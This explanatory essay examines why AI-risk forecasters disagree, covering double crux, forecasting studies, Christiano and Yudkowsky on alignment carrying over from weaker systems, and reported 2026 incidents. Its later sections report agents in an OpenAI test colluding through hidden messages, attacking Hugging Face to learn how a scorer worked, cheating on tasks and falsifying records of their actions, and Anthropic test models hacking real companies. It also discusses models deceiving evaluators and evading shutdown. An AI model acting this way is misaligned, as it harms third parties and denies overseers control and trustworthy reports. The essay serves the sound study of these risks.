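With the disputed words removed, Hubinger and Yudkowsky still disagree about Claude's preferences. Hubinger thinks it shows "pretty robustly good preferences", while Yudkowsky expects none of them to develop into anything like what humans would want. Their dispute is partly verbal, and the substantive part affects their forecasts less than the gap between their estimates suggests. Hubinger said the whole point of his essay was that Claude's good preferences shouldn't persuade anyone that alignment will be easy later.

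## Double crux and what searches for cruxes have found

Removing the disputed words from two published essays can show what their authors still disagree about, but not which of those disagreements would change their minds if settled. Only the authors know that, and they seldom write it down. Christiano did in his exchange with Yudkowsky, saying he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either of two research problems proved impossible. Each claim of impossibility is a crux for him, meaning that believing it would change his mind about whether his scheme could work. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Neither of Christiano's cruxes was a double crux, because Yudkowsky didn't call the underlying problem impossible either.

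### The procedure

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches people to look for double cruxes and calls the procedure "double crux". It works only if both people can admit that they may be wrong and assume that the other has reasons for their belief and is probably right about something. Both also have to think that the question has a true answer, and want to find it more than they want to win.

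They then go through these steps:

1. State the disagreement as exactly as possible, using numbers or observable events instead of vague words.
2. Each person lists their own cruxes, the claims on which their own view depends.
3. They compare lists and look for a claim that matters to both, which one accepts and the other rejects.
4. Each imagines learning that this claim is true, and then that it is false, and checks whether they would really change their mind.
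5. If nobody can check the claim yet, they treat it as a new disagreement and start again.

CFAR's example is a dispute over whether middle school pupils should wear uniforms. One person thinks they should because uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. The other opposes uniforms and thinks they have no such effect. If each would change their mind about uniforms on learning that they were wrong about this effect, they have a double crux. They can then keep asking what they would expect to see in schools that adopt uniforms until they reach a claim that someone could look up or test.

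Some people object that double crux can't settle a claim like "pupils should wear uniforms" because there is no true answer to find. CFAR replies that people use "should" as shorthand for several more definite claims, and that the first step is to ask which one they mean. This helps when two people want the same things for pupils. If they agreed about every effect of uniforms and still disagreed about whether pupils should wear them, they would have to argue about their values.

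People list their own cruxes because they know best what their beliefs depend on. In an ordinary argument, each side guesses what the other's view depends on and attacks that, so someone can easily spend ten minutes proving a point that could never have changed the other person's mind. Some people don't have a single crux. A person might have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough to support it, and CFAR advises saying so and carrying on.

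### Why a crux isn't the disputed claim in other words

Call the disputed claim A and the double crux B. Each party accepts two conditionals:

- If B, then A.
- If not B, then not A.

Together these imply that A is true exactly when B is. B may then seem to be a restatement of A, in which case finding B would explain nothing.

But the two claims go together only given the parties' other beliefs. Suppose two friends disagree about whether tomorrow's picnic will go ahead, and both think it will if and only if the weather is dry. "It will be dry" is a double crux for them, but it doesn't mean "the picnic will go ahead". If they heard that the host had hired a large tent, they would no longer infer one claim from the other, though neither sentence would have changed its meaning. "He is a bachelor" and "he is an unmarried man" do mean the same thing, so no news about the world could show that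 one is true and the other false.

If someone offers a crux that is connected to A by definition, we learn what they mean by A but not why they believe it.

### Cruxes with probabilities

Few people would reverse their view of AI after learning one fact, so a version with probabilities is more realistic. A person's probability for A depends on how likely they think B is, and on how likely they think A would be in each case:

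P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B)

This example uses Priya and Tom again, with new figures. Claim A is that people will fail to align the first AI system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Claim B is that alignment needs more than 500 researcher-years of work.

| | Priya | Tom | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is true | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| Chance of failure if B is true | 80% | 90% | 10 |
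| Chance of failure if B is false | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Chance of failure overall | 32% | 78% | 46 |

The last row is calculated from the others. It is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32 for Priya and 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 for Tom, a gap of 46 points. Settling B would cut the gap to 10 points whichever way it turned out, a reduction of 36 points, or 78 percent. The other 10 points come from something besides B, and Priya and Tom would need another crux to explain them.

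Settling B closes so much of the gap because Priya and Tom disagree about B. Suppose they kept their other figures but both gave B a 50 percent chance. Priya would put the chance of failure at 50 percent and Tom at 60, and after settling B they would still be 10 points apart. In general, if two people give B the same probability, their present gap is the average of the two gaps they might end up with. They therefore can't expect an answer about B to bring them closer, even if B matters a great deal to both of them.

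### How a verbal dispute shows up

In the first worked example with researcher-years, Tom called alignment hard and Priya didn't, though they agreed about the work and the odds. If they listed their cruxes, Tom would write that success is unlikely, and Priya would write that the work wouldn't take several thousand researcher-years. Each would accept the other's claim but say it had no bearing on whether alignment is hard.

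When people searching for cruxes have a merely verbal dispute, they agree on every B that either of them can think of but still differ over A. As with the method of elimination, this pattern isn't conclusive evidence that a dispute is verbal, because they may have missed the right B or may disagree about values.

Whether a dispute is verbal depends on whether the two people agree about the claims on both lists. Different lists aren't enough to show that it is verbal, because two people who mean the same thing by A can worry about different obstacles, and each may be wrong about the other's obstacles.

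People who follow CFAR's procedure should notice most verbal disputes at the first step, when they replace vague words with numbers and observations. CFAR counts it as a success if the disagreement disappears there. But the procedure starts from a disagreement that somebody has noticed, so it doesn't help when people agree only in words.

### Whether the procedure works

There seems to be no published trial of double crux. CFAR reports from experience that even clumsy attempts help. At a meeting in Chicago, pairs tried double crux for about fifteen minutes and reported moderate success. Members of another group tried to practise on disagreements they didn't really have and often found they had nothing to say.

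These reports can't show that looking for cruxes is what helps. People may do better because they have a task other than winning, and any friendly exercise might give them one. A proper trial would need a comparison group whose members talked for as long and as politely without looking for cruxes.

The nearest evidence comes from adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing theories agree in advance on what results would count for each side. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after taking part in one. About 34 percent said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said, in effect, "it's complicated". Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory holds and when their rival's does. These are participants' own accounts of whether they or their opponents changed their minds, and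 researchers who agree to work with an opponent are probably more open-minded than most.

### Christiano and Alfour on investment and larger systems

In December 2022 Christiano discussed AI risk over Slack with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They were trying to find out why Alfour was so much more pessimistic, though they didn't follow CFAR's steps.

Alfour began by saying that AI companies were in a race to the bottom. Christiano asked whether he meant that they would invest too little in alignment, that they would refuse to slow down, or something else. Alfour's main point turned out to be that money spent on alignment would seldom reach research that made a difference, because funders couldn't tell good work from bad. Christiano didn't see how this was related to a race.

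Christiano expected alignment to receive 5 to 50 percent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent. Christiano predicted that Alfour would look at the spending and say that much of it wasn't real alignment work, and Alfour agreed that this was his point. Suppose a company spent a fifth of its budget on getting its chatbots to behave. Christiano might count most of that money and Alfour very little. Both forecasts could then come true, and company accounts alone wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is therefore at least partly verbal. To get past it, Christiano proposed discussing particular kinds of work that he thought useful and Alfour might not, such as using AI assistants to help people supervise AI.

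Alfour agreed with Christiano's forecast that worries about safety would delay AI development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case where things end badly.

The cruxes they reached were about what happens after developers align a single system. Alfour feared that the system would become part of a larger arrangement of AI systems and tools that nobody had aligned, and that inspecting the parts wouldn't reveal what the whole was doing. Christiano agreed that the usual techniques wouldn't help much with that. He also agreed that a system given something as simple as pencil and paper might think in ways it couldn't on its own, and might even disempower everyone without representing that plan anywhere inside itself. But he thought Alfour had moved the difficulty to another system without explaining it. If aligning one system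 is hard only because it will build or join another that is hard to align, someone still has to say where the difficulty lies. He argued that developers would judge the first system's plans, including their effects on later systems.

They disagreed about two more possible cruxes: whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments on systems that aren't yet dangerous, and whether AI companies would slow down after a failed takeover attempt or a frightening laboratory result. Christiano was more hopeful about both. Neither man gave his odds of catastrophe alongside these cruxes, so nobody can calculate how much resolving any one of them would narrow the gap between their odds.

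### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did calculate this for a different pair of groups. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration they ran in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

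The study had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, who in an earlier tournament had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, and two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, recommended many of them.

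Everyone in both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below a million, or its yearly output below a trillion dollars, for at least a million years. This definition was specific enough that the two groups were very unlikely to be disagreeing about what "catastrophe" meant.

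For eight weeks they debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they tried to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The median forecasts hardly moved:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
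|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and they could have learned about the reaction without taking part in the debate.

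Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other group gave. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is. But if the dispute had been merely verbal, two months of restating each other's views should have revealed that.

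### How the researchers scored cruxes

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The researchers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour. For each, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers worked out the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

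They scored each question in two ways. Its "value of information" is how much a person should expect the answer to change their own forecast. Its "value of discrimination" is how much the answer is expected to change the gap between two people's forecasts. A question expected to narrow the gap is a convergent crux, and one expected to widen it is a divergent crux.

A question about alarming events can still have no value of information. In an example from Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data and code for the study, a sceptic with the alias Eve put the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent. She gave a 15 percent chance to a future in which AI played a part in at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and a cyberattack of some kind killed or injured at least a hundred people. The question scored zero for her because she would still put the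 chance of catastrophe at 3 percent if all that happened.

The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned group would be reassured if years went by without one. The researchers calculated that, for the median pair of one person from each group, the answer would narrow the gap by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

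Rosenberg and colleagues also compared each question with an oracle that simply told people whether AI would cause a catastrophe. At least half of each group had some question that was 5 to 10 percent as informative as the oracle. To show what this means, they describe a concerned person who starts at 25 percent. That person gives a 20 percent chance to some good news that would bring their forecast down to 6.2 percent. Without the good news, the forecast has to rise a little:

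(25 − 0.2 × 6.2) ÷ 0.8 = 29.7

So answers to the best questions would change individuals' views a good deal, but would do much less to bring the groups together, because the two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that had been caught seeking power in harmful ways. Popular topics, such as the effect of AI on the economy over the next few years, were weak cruxes for both groups.

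### Why so little of the gap closed

The simplest explanation is that 2030 is a long way from 2100. The researchers may also have missed better questions, and they didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together. Deliberate searching seems to help. In a related project, questions from structured interviews with AI experts were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, though that comparison used forecasts from only eight superforecasters.

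Arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect to raise their estimate. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently think they are more than 10 percent likely to learn something that would raise it to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to bring them much closer, because if one could, they would probably disagree less already. Priya and Tom are an exception, but their question brings them closer only because they give it such different probabilities. In FRI's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. When people agree about the near term, questions about it have little disagreement to remove.

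People may also interpret the cruxes themselves differently. When asked what they would conclude if an AI resisted being shut down, a worried person may picture a machine defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless incident that only technically fits the wording. Their forecasts would then be about different events. More exact wording would reduce this difference, but the sceptic might still be right that most such incidents would be harmless, which is a substantive claim about AI.

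One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. This makes sense if people expect their colleagues to respond to evidence that nobody can yet describe. But the question is disappointing as a crux because it leaves that evidence unspecified.

Some of the disagreement may be about how to reason. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. If two people differ over what counts as good evidence, the same result may make each more confident in their own view. A commenter on FRI's summary offered a less fundamental explanation: anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever kind of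 argument they usually prefer.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

The two groups were much closer on a question that covered a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or leave people with very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent.

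This question differs from the original in both its deadline and its list of outcomes, so the answers don't directly show which difference matters more. Another question kept the original deadline but used a milder outcome, AI killing more than 60 percent of people before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent. The groups were still 31 percentage points apart when only the outcome was relaxed, so the longer deadline probably accounts for much of the agreement.

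Other answers fit this explanation. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

People who argue about whether AI is "dangerous" without giving a date could therefore seem to disagree more than they do. The label "sceptic" also obscures how seriously some sceptics took small risks. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. But when the question named a date, the two groups disagreed substantively about the next eighty years.

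### What carries over to pessimists and moderates

FRI's study mostly compared moderates with sceptics who thought catastrophe very unlikely. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 4 to 65 percent at the start, but most of its members were moderates, and hardly any pessimists took part. The 5 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to the gap between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

The scoring method does carry over, and so does some of the arithmetic. A pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 percent can't give more than a 10 percent chance to evidence that would bring it down to 50. Even if the other 90 percent of possibilities made catastrophe certain, the average would already be 95:

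0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 100 = 95

Such a pessimist should expect most tests to confirm their view or leave it unchanged, as the sceptics did. A moderate at 25 percent could move a long way in either direction.

Pessimists and moderates might have better cruxes, because both take theoretical arguments seriously and both closely follow alignment research, the subject of the concerned group's best cruxes. The most and least worried members of that group differed by 61 points, far more than the 25 points between the two groups' medians. However, FRI searched for cruxes between the groups, and nobody seems to have run a similar search among people who were already worried.

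### Sorting the arguments on a podcast

Many more experts will talk to an interviewer for three hours than will spend two months arguing with an opponent. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare what guests had said about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* between 2018 and March 2026. Because they worked from interviews, they could compare guests who had never met.

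The models summarised each guest's views and broke them into conclusions and premises. They labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement, and added premises that a guest seemed to assume but did not state. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

On extinction and other existential risks, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same guest, which left 9,182. The models classified 82 percent of these pairs as conclusions that one person could not consistently hold together. For those pairs, the models identified the conflicting premises and picked out the "root" conflicts, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

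The roots were of these kinds, averaged over the pairs:

| Kind of conflict | Share of roots | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% |
| Values | 11% | 17% |
| Definitions | 4% | 5% |

Guests talked mostly about facts but disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues think this supports FRI's finding that people with opposing views of AI risk differ more in what they expect than in what they value.

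The models could find other patterns where they existed. On whether AI companions are good for human relationships, only 26 percent of the opposing pairs really contradicted each other. About 10 percent of the roots were definitions and 30 percent were values, because guests disagreed about what counts as a genuine connection. But this topic had so few conclusions that chance could explain why definitions and values came up so often.

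The 4 percent figure for definitional root conflicts about existential risk may understate how many of these arguments are verbal, because the method could easily miss verbal disputes. The models searched for incompatible claims about the same proposition, and two guests who use a word differently often seem to be discussing the same proposition when they aren't. People also tend not to state their definitions. The models had to infer 40 percent of the definitional premises and couldn't check them with the guests.

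In one of the published comparisons, the models counted the conclusions of two AI researchers, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, as contradictory. LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that people can manage them by improving systems gradually. Yampolskiy concludes that the problem of controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, because nobody can guarantee permanent safety. The models traced the conflict to whether AI will advance gradually, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether past success in countering new technologies is relevant when a failure would be final. Those look like real disagreements, but some of the conflict may come from LeCun and Yampolskiy setting different standards for success. Someone could accept that nobody can guarantee permanent safety and still think the risks manageable, just as people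 consider the risks of flying manageable even though nobody can guarantee that aeroplanes will never crash.

Two doctoral students checked whether the models had faithfully extracted thirty guests' arguments, and accepted 196 of the 200 arguments without reservation. Language models also determined which arguments conflicted and why. One host chose the guests, and they were explaining themselves to him and his audience, so they may have left out their real cruxes.

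The figures also don't cover disagreements about whether alignment is "hard". Koçak and colleagues compared opposing pairs only for existential risk, jobs and relationships, so nobody yet knows what share of the root conflicts over alignment would be definitional. The models classified 324 conclusions under alignment and control, more than under existential risk, and 164 of them were pessimistic and 102 optimistic.

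## Whether evidence from weaker systems carries over

Researchers can safely develop and test alignment methods only on AI systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether those methods will still work on the first system that could cause one. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much this practice will help with that first critical try.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

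1. The first system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe will operate under conditions that no earlier system faced.
2. Some failures of alignment appear only under those conditions.
3. If that system is misaligned, nobody gets a second attempt.
4. So good results with earlier systems don't show that this one will be safe.

Dangerous settings will be new to the system because developers can't train it by letting it kill people and marking that as a mistake. They have to train it in safe settings and hope that what it learns carries over. A more capable system also has more options, such as escaping its operators, which a chatbot that couldn't escape has never had to decide whether to do.

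Deception could keep some failures hidden until later, since a system that understands that its developers are judging it may behave well only to pass. Yudkowsky reasons that if deception appears about as early as the typical alignment problem, about half of the problems will first appear in systems that can already deceive people. Other failures may appear only when a system has a real opportunity, since it might seriously consider overpowering its operators only once it expects to win. Researchers can stage a fake opportunity for a weaker system and train it to behave, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce shallow patches that would break in a much more intelligent system.

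He grants that people can learn a lot from weaker systems and can try to provoke the later problems early. To rely on this, they would have to foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that also work on the real ones.

Yudkowsky's main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time their desires led them to do so. Then people invented contraception, and many used it to satisfy the same desires without having children. He thinks a rapid gain in an AI system's abilities could likewise break many safeguards at once. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment doesn't.

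The three premises support the conclusion, but the conclusion alone doesn't justify pessimism, because people sometimes succeed at things they could never fully rehearse. To show that catastrophe is likely, Yudkowsky must also show that serious new failures are likely and that people won't foresee or prevent them. He believes both claims, and most of his dispute with Christiano is about them.

### Christiano's reply

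Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* lists nineteen agreements and then twenty-seven disagreements, which he says he mostly states without argument. It ends by assessing Yudkowsky's reasoning. Christiano's main complaint is that Yudkowsky is much more confident in his conclusions than his arguments justify.

The first disagreement is about how useful information from weaker systems will be for the critical try. Christiano says Yudkowsky often slides from the claim that nobody can repeat that try to the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment beforehand. Yudkowsky doesn't hold the second claim, since he expects weaker systems to provide information. Christiano points out that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, theoretical questions to answer, and standards for understanding a system's insides that they can't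 yet meet.

He also denies that the conditions will be new in the way Yudkowsky thinks. He argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a "drastic" leap from low intelligence to high. Developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases, so each stage differs only slightly from the last. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found the same disagreement in a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, published in a MIRI series. Shah expected AI systems' rules of thumb to deepen gradually until they amounted to planning, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

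The two sides may be using "drastic" differently. AI abilities could rise smoothly while a system's chance of defeating its operators goes from negligible to good within one generation of models. Christiano's point about gradual training doesn't rule this out. But he also argues that training weeds out systems that hide their abilities, because developers keep selecting for impressive results. People would therefore see systems do slightly less impressive things before any system could do the most dangerous ones.

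Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, they lose regardless of the other problems, and if they solve it, they can see those problems and work on them. This is a good answer to the worry that deception would hide other problems. It is less convincing for problems that appear only when a system has a real opportunity to misbehave, because even an honest system might be wrong about what it would do with power it has never had.

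He prefers to compare AI training to animal breeding rather than natural selection, because developers shape AI systems on purpose. If people were bred to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks they would probably stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully managed the breeding, he thinks the process might break down only far beyond current human abilities. He calls this a more tentative conclusion than Yudkowsky's.

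Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. He also concedes that people will have to rely more on careful reasoning than on feedback for some of the most important questions, and that there may not be much time between weak systems and very strong ones. He accepts that, past some level of ability, a system with almost any motive would behave well in training to keep its influence. He thinks all this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science. A company could ignore the danger even if its researchers had enough evidence to find it.

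A commenter on Christiano's reply suggested a position between the two. Experiments might prevent all the embarrassing failures and still leave a few that nobody could have prepared for. The risk would then depend partly on how long people had to operate dangerous systems before better methods arrived.

### Why the argument has lasted

In an early online exchange, Christiano proposed turning most alignment problems into things for an AI system to learn. For example, it could learn from people's judgements that a plan with huge side effects is bad. He said the difficulty of learning each of these things was an empirical question, and hoped Yudkowsky would agree at least about that.

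Yudkowsky answered that he was nervous about whether their disagreement could be tested before "the mission-critical stage". He imagined simple systems going wrong and Christiano replying that better prediction would fix the fault. Yudkowsky said that even if that were true, the world might end first. He also imagined that if the experiments went well, he would object that the researchers had tested the system on the same kind of problem they had trained it on, and Christiano would reply that a more intelligent system would cope better with new problems.

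Each man's reply would be fair, because it follows from what he already believed about stronger systems. But if both men can explain either success or failure, experiments on simple systems will seldom change their minds.

During the 2021 conversations, Richard Ngo, another researcher, asked Yudkowsky for advance predictions from his theory of how powerful planners behave, to test whether its central concept was exact enough to predict anything. Yudkowsky replied that some ideas are more like probability theory, which mostly helps people reason about what they observe, than like Newton's theory of gravity, which led astronomers to a new planet. Christiano made a similar request in 2022. He argued that if the previous twenty years had supported Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to predict AI developments better than people who didn't share them.

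This request seems fair. A theory about what happens beyond a threshold may imply little about what happens before it, so the lack of earlier predictions doesn't refute the theory. But if events before the threshold can't count against the theory, they can't have given it much support either.

### What a good test result is worth

Suppose Priya and Tom are waiting for the results of a safety test on a new model. They want to know whether present methods will carry over, meaning that the methods will also align the first system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Both think the model is very likely to pass if the methods used to train it will carry over, but they disagree about how likely it is to pass if those methods won't.

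| | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the methods will carry over | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of passing if they will | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of passing if they won't | 30% | 90% |
| Chance that they will carry over, if the model passes | 82.6% | 10.5% |
| Chance that they will carry over, if it fails | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows follow from the others. If the model passes, for example, Priya's new figure is:

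(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.826

If the model passes, the gap between Priya and Tom widens from 50 points to 72, even though both saw the same result and reasoned correctly from it. If it fails, the gap shrinks to about 4 points, almost entirely because Priya changes her mind. So moderates may grow more confident with each well-behaved model while pessimists hardly change their views, even if neither group is ignoring the evidence.

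Tom might expect a pass because he thinks the model is pretending, or because he thinks it really is well disposed but will change as its abilities and training do. Hubinger has the second worry. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, he says he doesn't believe present models are secretly misaligned.

### Human dispositions in later models

Garriga-Alonso argued for optimism in his reply to Hubinger there. A language model learns from human writing, so the characters it can play are mostly human. That writing contains hardly any examples of how a misaligned superintelligence would behave, and he thinks drawing out such a character would take an enormous amount of further training. Any misaligned characters that do appear should therefore misbehave in ways people can recognise. He also counts present models as evidence against the older pessimistic theory, because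 he thinks they look more like "multitudes of humans" than the ruthless optimisation that the theory led people to expect.

Hubinger answers that greater ability changes which characters training favours. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly and scores poorly, so training discards that character. A stronger model could imitate one well enough for training to keep the character, and if such a character were misaligned, it might be much better at hiding its misalignment. He adds that if long real-world tasks reward models for gathering power, human decency can survive that training only in a form compatible with seeking power.

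Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree about whether later training will undo the good behaviour of present models. The evidence so far comes only from models whose work people can still check, so it supports Garriga-Alonso's account of where the good behaviour comes from better than it supports his forecast that the behaviour will last. Amodei thinks models inherit many human motives from human writing, but in a passage that Transformer quotes, he says problems are especially likely once AI systems become more powerful than people, because the systems will have many more possible actions.

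Part of the debate in the comments on Hubinger's essay was about which unit to measure progress in. Garriga-Alonso hoped that each aligned model could help align the next, since the step between them is small. Hubinger objected that progress is exponential, so the steps keep getting larger. Another commenter asked what Hubinger was measuring. The length of the tasks that models can complete has been growing exponentially, but scores based on how often one model beats another have been rising roughly linearly. Both descriptions can fit the same models. The substantive question is whether one model can reliably supervise its successor, and the choice of unit doesn't settle it.

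### Better behaviour and higher stakes

A method can work better on every new system and still not work well enough. The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes this view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026). He writes that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But he thinks the improvement is too slow for the higher stakes that come with greater abilities. Models are still sometimes dishonest, and they still game their tests and give way to users who try to trick them.

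Expected damage can rise even as failures become rarer. For example, if a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one but each failure does a hundred times as much damage, the expected damage is ten times greater.

Barak and Hubinger seem to disagree about what developers have already tested, but their claims are compatible. Barak thinks AI has arguably passed the point where people can keep it safe by supervising it themselves, and that alignment has kept improving because models can monitor other models. Hubinger says people can still understand what a model did by reading the record. Both can be true, because a person may be able to understand any one record without having time to read a million of them. Barak's evidence shows that supervision can cope with more work, but it is weaker evidence that supervision can cope with work no person could understand.

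He regarded the lack of serious scheming or collusion among models as perhaps the best news in AI safety so far. He warned that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they can often tell what situation they are in. Four months later, a large number of AI agents colluded.

### The incident of July 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards removed. METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators, who published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models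 and data.

Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

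The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, says they managed this in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to notice. The agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were instead trying to fool the scorer. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, so they may have missed something.

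OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and traces it partly to training. Complex cheating became more common during one training run, which then rewarded it. Agents also learned to work together in settings where this was allowed, and OpenAI believes they carried the habit over to settings where it wasn't. In late May, some staff noticed agents leaving messages for one another, but the people who led the response to a security incident in early July didn't know about the message board or realise what the agents' communication meant.

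The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the findings matched "exactly what has been predicted" even more closely than he had thought possible. Scott Alexander, another blogger, had already argued in *The Hugging Face Incident* that the attack counted against the idea that human-like models had removed the old danger. He thinks learning from human writing gave only a temporary reprieve, because companies then train models to complete tasks, which gives the models goals based on success. He also lists reasons for caution, including that the test itself invited hacking and that OpenAI may have set it up badly.

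A moderate can accept all of this and still side with Christiano. The failure happened before AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, outsiders were able to study it, and OpenAI found causes it can try to remove. That is how Christiano expects people to learn. The missed signs from May also fit his concession that institutions may fail even when the evidence is available.

The attack weakens two of the more optimistic arguments. Barak can no longer cite a lack of collusion, although these agents colluded mostly against a scorer rather than people. Garriga-Alonso's claim that misaligned characters would misbehave recognisably partly held up, since the agents often wrote down their intentions, but OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, more than a week after it began. Cotra, one of the investigators, fears that future agents will hide their activity better and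 that people may not get another warning this clear.

Training had rewarded these agents for cheating, so the attack shows that bad training can do more damage than its developers expected. The pessimists' main claim is about how well-trained agents behave in new conditions, and it remains untested.

Anthropic then looked for similar incidents in its own tests. Mowshowitz reports in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the company had mistakenly left internet access on in 141,006 test runs, and that its models hacked real companies in three of them. In one case the model realised that the target was real and stopped, and in the other two it carried on. Mowshowitz considers this a failure of alignment as well as security, because the models should have recognised a real target and raised the alarm.

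Three cases in 141,006 is a rate of about 0.002 percent, which would be excellent for most products. But a dangerous system would also run many times, so the first critical try may really be a long series of tries. If failures that nobody could undo happened at the same rate and independently, the chance of completing that many runs without one would be:

(1 − 3/141,006)<sup>141,006</sup> ≈ e<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.05

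None of the actual failures was of that kind, and the rate might be much lower for actions that a model could recognise as catastrophic. The calculation only shows that good behaviour in nearly every test isn't enough when a single failure would be final.

### What would change each side's mind

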